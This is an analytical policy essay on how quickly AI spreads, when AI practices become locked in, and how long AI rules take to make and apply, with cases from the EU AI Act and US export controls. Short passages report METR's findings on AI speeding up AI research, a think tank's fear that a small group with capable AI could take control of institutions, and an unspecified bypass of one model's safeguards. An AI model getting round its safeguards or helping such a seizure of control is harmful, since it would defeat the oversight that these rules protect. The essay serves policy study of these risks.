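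When factories first bought electric motors, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but barely raised productivity. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. This layout required new buildings and new management habits, and owners had little reason to scrap a working factory. Around 1900, electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

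In research summarized by the IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that the productivity gains from steam came only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented an improved engine. One reason was that steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. This hardly applies to generative AI, which workers already use in most occupations. The other reason was that people had to reorganize production, which could be just as true of AI.

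A worker who uses a chatbot to draft the same reports for the same manager is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept its shafts. On this account, the data so far are what one would expect early on: many users, little time saved and almost no effect that executives can see. But the data would look the same if the technology never got past this stage, so they can't show that a larger change is coming.

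### The case for slow change

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because progress has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay list the stages and a way to measure each.

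| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, safety concerns |
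| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

The commonly cited adoption rates describe the third stage, while the practices that are hardest to reverse develop mostly in the fourth. Narayanan and Kapoor warned against confusing the two. They noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. From that they calculated a gain in labor productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

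Their range is now out of date, since the August 2026 figure of 5.3 percent is above it. Part of the difference comes from measurement, because the current series gives 4.1 percent for 2024. Their productivity figures imply that an hour of AI use saves 15 minutes, while workers in August 2026 reported saving about 24. The gain is therefore larger than Narayanan and Kapoor estimated, but still only about 2 percent, even if workers put all of the saved time to use.

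Narayanan also uses radiology to show why a capable system may not replace a profession. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so that automating the tasks doesn't automate the job. He doesn't attribute the growth to any skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

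The argument has since shifted toward what governments could do about the bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think human and organizational change will set the pace. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, but they also criticize people who point to the trials without asking whether testing could be faster, for example through computer simulation.

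If laws and procedures slow AI down, a government that relaxes them will have less time to set rules before practices settle. For example, a drug regulator that accepts simulated trials would speed up change in its own field, so it can't use past delays to predict how long it has.

### The case for fast change

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to compare AI's spread with that of the personal computer. In the blogger's view, social media, search engines and smartphones are closer to AI, and they took off in years rather than decades. The blogger also doubts that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and suggests that it may need a new one, because it can do some of the thinking. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their own ideas. oliviahelens acknowledges that the writer Scott Alexander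 had already made several of the same arguments.

Another objection is that surveys of adults leave out software that businesses connect directly to AI models, and oliviahelens thinks they probably miss the heaviest individual users too. AI companies' revenue and the number of tokens they process would capture both. But revenue understates the growth in use when token prices fall, as they did for Ramp's customers in autumn 2026, and token counts can overstate the growth in work, since an agent may read an entire archive to answer one question.

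Still, token use at Ramp's customers grew far faster than the number paying for AI. If the extra tokens went to automated processes, surveys of hours would have missed the increase, so the direct measures of depth could be too low where change is fastest.

The most important argument for fast change is that agents may need less reorganization than motors did. A motor could only turn a shaft, so owners had to redesign their factories to get the most out of it. An agent can open the same files, fill in the same forms and reply to the same emails as an employee. It may also do some of the reorganizing itself, such as writing the software that connects two departments. If that is right, an office could go from light use to heavy dependence in a year or two, without having to replace buildings.

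Software development is the best place to test this argument, because programmers took up AI early and can check much of its work automatically. Their jobs have changed deeply in a few years. oliviahelens notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90 percent of its own code, and that people at some companies now write very little code by hand.

The effect on finished software is much smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the upper estimate, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Releases may lag because people still have to review the code and decide what to build. Developers may also be putting more into each release, or writing internal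 tools that never appear as releases. The result supports the slow side's view that speeding up one step exposes the next bottleneck, but it doesn't show how long that bottleneck will last.

### Reliability and checking

Much of the dispute depends on how easily people can check AI's work. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks with a verifiable answer, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. AI systems now prove theorems that had long gone unproved, and software can check each step of a proof. But in tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

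How much work an agent saves depends on how predictable its errors are, as well as on its accuracy. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard describes a paper, with Kapoor and Narayanan among its authors, that calls for measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets 95 right. Processing an invoice by hand takes ten minutes and checking one takes eight. If the errors could be anywhere, staff must check all 100 and redo five, which takes 850 minutes instead of 1,000. If the errors occur only on the five invoices in foreign currencies, staff can do those by hand and leave the rest to the agent, which takes 50 minutes. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but the company has a reason to reorganize the department only in the second.

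Work whose results are easy to check, such as coding, is likely to change first, and a national average for AI use at work won't show when it does. Social work is likely to change more slowly, because nobody can quickly tell whether an assessment of a family was right. But this difficulty doesn't always protect people, because an organization can reorganize without checking properly, and harm may then take longer to appear.

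The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035, and objects mainly to calling AI normal rather than to the idea that institutions are slow. Kapoor has also worked with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), they expected AI to have an economic impact comparable to the internet's, but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

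### Numbers that could settle it by 2028

Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over three years, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent. Employees in the United States, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The three years end between November 2028 and January 2029, so repeating the survey then would show whose expectations were more accurate.

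These forecasts are closer to the slow case. The American figure amounts to 0.75 percent a year, and national productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. Official statistics could therefore confirm only a very large effect by 2028. Surveys with direct questions about AI and data on software will be more useful.

Neither side has published forecasts for the series below, so the thresholds are rough inferences from their arguments. If the share of hours spent using AI kept growing at its pace since 2024, it would be between 7 and 11 percent in August 2028, depending on whether the trend is measured up to August 2026 or up to the spring, when the share was higher. Time savings would be about 3 percent.

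| Series | Latest figure | By late 2028, if change is slow | By late 2028, if change is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours spent using AI | 5.3% | Up to 11% | 15% or more |
| Share of US work hours saved | 2.1% | About 3% | Above 4% |
| Executives reporting no effect on productivity | 89% | Most | Fewer than half |
| Tasks for which most workers doing them use AI | A minority | Still a minority | A majority |
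| Software releases compared with coding activity | Up 30%, against up to 180% | Gap remains | Releases catch up |

The first two series could miss fast change caused by agents. Someone who hands a two-day task to an agent may spend ten minutes using AI, so the share of hours could stay flat or fall while the work changes completely. The top answer to the question about time saved is "more than 4" hours, so a worker whose agent saved 20 hours would choose the same answer as one who saved five. If analysts counted that answer as five hours, the series couldn't go above about 5 percent until more people used AI at work.

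Bick, Blandin and Deming could fix the second problem by adding higher brackets, but this would create a break in the series like the one in the Census data. Until then, a regulator should treat a plateau in either series with caution and look at the task-level rates too. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* also reports new Census Bureau data on how much faster workers finish tasks with AI, which could be a second check. Signs of reorganization will probably appear first in business and finance jobs and in software, where use is already deepest.

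## Judging when a practice becomes hard to reverse

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* argues that people keep an old technology unless the discounted future gains from a better one exceed the cost of switching. A practice therefore becomes hard to reverse once the switching cost exceeds those gains. Adoption rates and hours of use don't measure this cost directly.

Suppose a law firm uses an AI tool to summarize contracts, and the tool sometimes exposes clients' data. A safer tool would save the firm $20,000 a year, or $100,000 over five years without discounting. Switching would cost $40,000 today, and that cost rises by 50% each year as staff build templates and records around the old tool. The cost passes $100,000 after about two and a quarter years, and from then on the firm has no financial reason to switch.

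But the leaks also harm clients. If the safer tool is worth $300,000 to the firm and its clients together, the switching cost passes that amount in about year five. In the years between, the firm won't switch voluntarily, but a rule requiring it to would still do more good than it cost. A regulator who can compel the switch should use the later date, and one who can only issue guidance should use the earlier one.

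### Scale and learning

Some technologies get better as more people use them, because their makers learn from experience and spread their costs over more customers. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that small accidents early on can then decide which of two technologies wins. The payoffs below apply Puffert's version of Arthur's model, from *Path Dependence*, to firms that choose one after another between two AI tools.

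| | Payoff from tool A | Payoff from tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that naturally prefer A | 10 + 0.1 for each user of A | 8 + 0.1 for each user of B |
| Firms that naturally prefer B | 8 + 0.1 for each user of A | 10 + 0.1 for each user of B |

Half of the firms naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At first, every firm picks the tool it prefers, so A's lead follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with each choice. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, its extra users are worth more than 2, which outweighs a natural preference for B. Every later firm then chooses A, so A's lead can only grow.

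On average, one of the tools gets 21 users ahead after 441 firms (21 × 21) have chosen. If A takes that lead after exactly 441 choices, it has 231 users and B has 210. A regulator would see only 52 percent of firms using the leader on the day the market locked in. In this model, lock-in depends on the leader's margin, not on the total number of users.

The subsidy needed to steer the market keeps rising after that. When A is 50 users ahead, a regulator must pay more than 3 per firm to win back even the firms that naturally prefer B. When A is 100 ahead, it must pay more than 8. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, warned that a large enough subsidy would drive out the leader rather than restore a balance.

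Arthur assumed that nobody owns or promotes the technologies, but AI companies do, and one that falls behind can cut its prices or release a better model. The 1983 paper also notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of extra users level off.

### Compatibility

A technology is harder to change when other things have to fit it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. In the early 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rival designs were appearing. Then teachers developed touch typing on Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout.

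By the mid-1890s the typewriter industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better machines removed the original reason for the layout, which was to stop the type bars from jamming. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining was expensive for typists, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

Chatbot users are less tied to what they have learned than typists are to QWERTY, because they write in ordinary language and can use the same skill with another chatbot. The connections between programs are more like QWERTY. *GENESIS* (2026), a paper on using agents in mobile network research, reports that agent software is converging on shared conventions for the files that hold an agent's instructions. A shared format makes it easier to switch suppliers, but the format itself becomes harder to change.

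Railways have the same problem. Spain's tracks are a different width from France's, and they have stayed that way because converting them would cost an estimated $5 billion. A rule about what AI agents must record, such as who authorized a payment, would therefore be easiest to introduce before a shared format spreads, even if few people use agents at that point.

### Contracts, habits and interest groups

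Money already spent on a machine ties the owner to it only for as long as it lasts. Contracts also bind for a limited time, and their end dates are known in advance. California State University renewed its subscription to ChatGPT Edu for three years at $13 million a year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). Unless the university can leave early, its next easy chance to change supplier comes in about 2029.

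Renewal prices show how locked in a customer is. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a supplier invests in winning customers and then profits from them once they can't easily leave. At the University of California, Davis, however, renewal cut the annual price of ChatGPT Edu from $240 to $144, according to the university's *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. That suggests weak lock-in, although the new contract also limits daily use, so the university may be paying less for a reduced service.

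People seem to have only a weak habit of using any one company's chatbot. In a survey of 170 active users reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 percent used at least two AI models, and 52.9 percent used three or more. They could still have a strong habit of using chatbots in general.

Interest groups can add legal obstacles to practical ones. In Britain, mines owned many of the small wagons that carried coal by rail. The law obliged railways to carry these outdated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent, according to research that Puffert summarizes. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the small wagons in 1915, but they survived until the government nationalized the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

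Businesses that sell AI services could gain similar protection if a law or a long contract gives them a right to compensation. They can also threaten to leave. CFG points out that large technology companies have repeatedly bargained by threatening to withdraw from whole regions.

| Mechanism | Example in AI | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and learning | A coding tool that improves with use | Whether the leader's advantage in quality grows with its lead in users |
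| Compatibility | Agents that share an instruction format | How many other products would stop working after a change |
| Sunk investment and contracts | A university's subscription | Cost and staff time to replace it, and the contract's end date |
| Habit | Asking a chatbot for advice | How many users come back after a week without it |
| Interest groups | Firms that sell AI screening of job applicants | Their revenue from the practice and any right to compensation |

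### The case against lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis deny that QWERTY is an example of harmful lock-in. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they find virtually no evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard is better. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days, but Liebowitz and Margolis showed that claims of a dramatic advantage rested on dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies they prefer put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent. Puffert cites a higher estimate of about 10 percent but agrees that retraining wouldn't pay.

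In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices shape present ones, and that some turn out badly because nobody could have known better. They doubt that markets often persist in known errors that were worth the cost of fixing, partly because the supplier of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and make a profit later. A 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in *Battle of the Keys* (2021) on the blog Jane Takes on History, supports them. Hossain and Morgan looked for cases in which a market stayed with an inferior product and found none.

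The coal wagons are the strongest counterexample in Puffert's survey. Replacing them would have earned society a return of about 24 percent a year. But Puffert doesn't consider the case settled, because nobody has calculated whether the benefits would also have covered the cost of changing the law. The wagons soon disappeared after the government changed the ownership.

The objection is weaker as a guide to regulation than as a defense of markets. Collingridge's dilemma implies that the window for setting rules can close without anyone making an avoidable error. The remedy of selling a better product cheaply at first also depends on customers who benefit from that product. Job applicants don't choose the software that screens them, so a vendor with a fairer product may have no buyers. But the objection does show that a practice isn't locked in just because it is widespread. Anyone who claims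 lock-in should be able to name a better alternative and estimate the cost of switching to it.

### How easily people switch models

Software developers who pay per use for AI models switch to new ones quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, moved to the newest one within two months. The pattern was less clear for Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most used Gemini model after several newer versions came out, although its share fell below half within about a month.

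Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on the same marketplace, OpenRouter, from 2024 to 2026. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks and fell to about 4 percent after a year. Newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, but Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to move more slowly because they have to test each integration.

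Developers have also moved between types of model. In mid-2025, closed models, which customers can use only through the owner or its partners, handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models, which had about 90 percent of their performance. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American companies handled only 23 percent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The 80 and 23 percent figures don't cover exactly the same companies, but the drop is far too large to be explained by that difference.

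This is good evidence against lock-in to one company, but it provides little evidence about lock-in to AI itself. A programmer who changes models every two months is no closer to working without one. A rule that only requires a different model or different settings can therefore still work if it comes late, while a rule that requires people to do a task without AI has to come earlier.

### Where lock-in may be stronger

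*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how, in workplace software, companies may fit their development processes, tests, records and staff skills to one AI provider. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that software vendors deepen this dependence by adding AI features to products that firms already rely on. Firms that write their own software keep the code and can change AI providers more easily.

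Agents could weaken this kind of lock-in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when the only obstacle is the labor of moving data and testing connections, agents can remove it by doing that work. These arguments are theoretical, but a firm could test them cheaply by running one department without its AI tools for a week and recording which work stops.

**Agent permissions** are harder to trace. An agent may need permission to read files, send messages or spend money, and *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes platforms that manage these permissions together with the agent's tools and performance records. Agents also store memories of past work. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) notes that these may build up for months or years, while the models that use them change much sooner, and that the original evidence needed to rebuild the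 memories may no longer exist. A useful early measure would be how many permissions an organization has granted and how many it has reviewed in the past year.

**Personal companions** may also keep their users for longer. In role-play, the marketplace category closest to companions, Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model took seven months to lose half its share of use, compared with nine weeks in programming. Users may be attached to a character's manner, or may care less about a model's abilities. They also can't easily move their conversation history from one company to another. But developers stop serving a typical model version after 16 months, so companies already impose changes on users who would rather keep the old one.

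### Practices reversed after almost everyone used them

Governments have reversed several practices that had become nearly universal, including the use of leaded gasoline. Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923, and by 1970 almost all American gasoline contained it. Regulators first limited it in the 1970s, when new cars began to have catalytic converters. Lead ruins the converters, so drivers switched to unleaded fuel as they replaced their cars. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a further steep cut would cost about half a billion dollars a year and bring benefits worth several times as much. The main harm from the delay was that two generations of children had already breathed the lead.

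| Practice | Became common | Rule took effect | Delay | Cost of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline in American cars | 1920s | First limits in the 1970s, full ban in 1996 | About 50 years to the first limits, 70 to the ban | New refining equipment and new cars |
| Phones in New York City schools | 2015, when the city lifted an earlier ban | September 2025, under a state law | 10 years | $13.5 million statewide for storing phones, plus staff time |
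| Social media for Australians under 16 | After 2006 | December 2025 | About 19 years | Age checks, and lost contact between friends |
| Student use of AI in New York City and Los Angeles schools | 2023 | September 2026 | About 3 years | Schools lose tools they had started to use |

Australia's social media law took effect a year after parliament passed it, and in January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed about 4.7 million children's accounts. That doesn't show that the children stopped using the platforms, since some can open new accounts with a false age.

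School bans on AI are the closest test of whether a practice can be reversed. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City blocked it in January 2023, but by that summer both were moving towards allowing it, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In September 2026 New York banned student-facing AI up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Klein, 2026). Los Angeles suspended generative AI on its devices for a year for all its 378,000 students.

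So far these are only announcements. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning off generative AI across a whole district is very difficult and maybe impossible. A district controls its own laptops but not the phones that students use for homework. New York's first ban lasted about four months. The second will be harder to drop because the parents and teachers who campaigned for it have organized, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to resist any retreat.

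In all four cases, a government could apply its rule through a limited number of refiners, schools or platforms, and this mattered more than the number of users. Most of the delay came before anyone passed a rule, while evidence and political support built up, and the harm done in those years was often permanent.

### Closing events that need no mass adoption

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Some companies publish them so that anyone can download the model and run it. Once people have copies, the company can't recall them, correct them or see what people do with them. A rule on whether to release a model therefore has to be in place before the release, however few people download the model.

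Open models follow closed ones closely. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the gap between the best of each at about three months in December 2026. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026. A government that starts work on a rule when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model would have only a few months before an open model could match it.

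Old weights can still do harm after the quick loss of sales that Zhang and colleagues measured. A model's commercial value depends on how it compares with its rivals, but a model trained in 2024 has the same abilities today as it did then. After an open model's release, regulators can still act on the services that run it and on defenses against misuse.

The window for setting rules can also close when a company reaches a capability internally, before the public can use it. The best outside evidence on the pace of internal progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

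METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate is 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It is uncertain whether the finding extends to messier work.

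A capability that would have taken two years to reach at the old pace would take one year at twice that pace, and between about 8 and 22 months across METR's full range. A regulator who had set a deadline from the old trend would need to make it about 2 to 16 months earlier.

Outsiders may also learn of such an event late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other AI developers.

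CFG argues that the window for setting rules is closing, partly because it expects AI progress to accelerate. It estimates that more computing power and better algorithms together multiply effective capability 12 to 15 times each year. If AI then speeds up its own development, years of progress could take months, and a new rule could be obsolete within months of taking effect. CFG also fears that a small group with very capable AI could gain control of critical institutions, even without public adoption.

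Kapoor and colleagues, who expect organizations to set the pace of change, would give more weight to user numbers and depth of use. Which measure matters most depends largely on how many people it takes to cause the harm. One person with a downloaded model could carry out a cyberattack, so the release date matters most for that harm. AI can't displace a profession until many employers use it, so what matters most is how many have adopted it and how far they have reorganized their work around it.

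### A checklist for setting a closing date

1. Write down exactly what the rule would make people do: change a setting, change supplier, redesign the practice or stop it.
2. Check whether a single act, such as releasing weights, could make the rule useless. If so, set the closing date at the earliest plausible date of that act, whatever the adoption rate.
3. Otherwise, estimate the cost of switching now and a year ago, and project when it will exceed the gain from switching. Include harm to people who didn't choose the technology if the rule can compel a switch.
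4. Look for dates already fixed by contracts, technical standards or planned purchases.
5. Find out who could make the change for everyone at once. If a few companies or institutions can, the closing date may be years later than user numbers suggest.
6. Record a range rather than a single date, and name the measurement that would move it.

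## Measuring how long rules take to make and apply

Many accounts of a rule's lead time count only the years it spends in parliament. CFG, for instance, says the EU's AI Act took "over three years to pass". That figure leaves out more than half of the time it will have taken for the Act's most demanding duties to apply. The table divides the lead time of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, into five parts.

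| Part | What happens | Dates for the AI Act | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Officials study a problem and ask whether it needs a rule | White paper in February 2020, consultation until June 2020 | 4 |
| Drafting | They write a proposal | June 2020 to 21 April 2021 | 10 |
| Passing | Legislators amend and adopt it, and it enters into force | 21 April 2021 to 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Preparing | Companies and authorities get ready | 1 August 2024 to 2 December 2027 | 40 |
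| Enforcing | Authorities act against companies that ignore the rule | From 2 December 2027 | Not yet known |

The four known parts add up to 93 months. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, takes eight months longer because its duties start on 2 August 2028. Counting only from the proposal gives 79 months, or 87 for AI built into regulated products.

That is close to normal for a large EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took 76 months from its proposal in January 2012 until it began to apply in May 2018.

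Some of the AI Act's rules arrived much sooner, with the first prohibitions applying 45 months after the proposal. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, started enforcing the Act together with national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes have had to carry a label.

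The time between a rule starting to apply and its enforcement is the hardest part to predict. The first large fine under the GDPR came in January 2019, eight months after the law began to apply, when France's regulator fined Google €50 million.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

In 2024, the AI Act's high-risk duties were scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. An estimate of the time from proposal to application based on the original date for stand-alone systems would have been a fifth too short.

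The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, attribute the delay to missing standards and institutions. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system has to be accurate and its maker has to manage its risks. Technical standards turn these requirements into things an engineer can test, and the law presumes that a company following an approved standard complies. The European standards bodies were late with them. Member states were also late in naming the authorities that will supervise companies and the bodies that will certify some products. Without these, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant and pay more for it.

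In November 2025, the European Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose the fixed dates instead, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. A floating date would have spared companies from complying without standards. But slow work on the standards, which companies' own experts help write, could then have postponed the law indefinitely. With fixed dates, lawmakers will face the same choice again in 2027 if the standards are still missing.

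The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), only six days before the original deadline. Until then, a careful company had to keep preparing for duties it expected lawmakers to postpone.

The dates also leave out a delay for systems already on sale. A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital scanner with fixed software could stay exempt for years. A system built on a language model that its maker replaces every few months would lose the exemption sooner if regulators treat the replacement as a significant change.

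Enforcement will also add time. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, only the AI Office supervises that system. If a national authority asks the office to act against such a system, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will.

The amendment weakens one of CFG's arguments, its prediction that the AI Act would be difficult to amend. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it was in force just over eight months later, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* records 423 votes in favor, 57 against and 174 abstentions in the final vote. Companies and governments both wanted the postponement, though, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly the EU could add duties that companies oppose.

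### A ban in nine months

The Omnibus also adds a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. Many of these are "nudification" apps, which alter a photograph to make the person in it appear naked.

Non-consensual intimate deepfakes of real people became a scandal in early 2026, when users were making them with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened investigations. On 11 March the European Commission confirmed that the AI Act didn't ban systems that can produce this material, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

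By then lawmakers were already closing the gap. The Council had added a ban to its position the day before, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole Omnibus without one. Parliament adopted its own version on 26 March (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament adopted position on Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and the two institutions reached a deal on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), just under nine months after the Council's amendment and about eleven months after the scandal.

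Much of this speed came from using the Omnibus, which was already halfway through the process and had to pass before August. If the Commission had instead proposed a separate law in March 2026, at the Omnibus's pace it would have entered into force around mid-November. With the same four months for companies to prepare, the ban would have applied in March 2027.

The ban also needed no new standards. It covers systems made to produce such images, and systems that foreseeably produce them because their providers haven't taken reasonable precautions. The recitals list precautions that large companies already use, such as filters on users' requests and the system's output. Existing law in many countries already recognized the harm.

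It's too early to say whether the ban works. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can add a filter for all its users. The Act doesn't apply to a private person who uses a downloaded model for personal purposes, so stopping that person depends on criminal law.

### Export controls within hours

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the company did so the same day. The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered exports of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had never applied export controls to AI models in this way.

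The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon. The company couldn't comply by blocking only foreigners, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the controls 18 days later, on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic then restored access to Fable worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

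Nobody outside the government knows when officials began work on the letter. They had reason to start in April, when Anthropic announced how good Mythos was at hacking, so the longest plausible lead time is about two months. No new law had to be drafted or passed, because Congress had given the department its power over exports years earlier. Officials only had to make a decision and send a letter, and the company could turn off the model on its own servers.

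That speed depends on conditions few AI practices meet. The power covers exports, so it couldn't stop an American school from using a chatbot to grade essays. The order named only Anthropic's models, and it would have been useless if the company had already published their weights.

Acting within hours also left no time to check the reasons. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had heard only verbally about a possible way around Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and the government has never published its own evidence.

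The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is hostile to the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It calls for Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with published reasons and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair statutory process. Such a law would probably take years to pass, after which each use of it could take days.

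### A framework without a published text

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. He signed it 12 days late because the White House had called off a ceremony on 21 May over fears that the order would harm American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, and the signed version allows up to 30.

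The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They also had to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models the framework covers. The 30-day review takes place before a company shares a model with selected partners, so it can also delay the public release. The review therefore has its own lead time as a rule, but it also adds a little time before each closing date.

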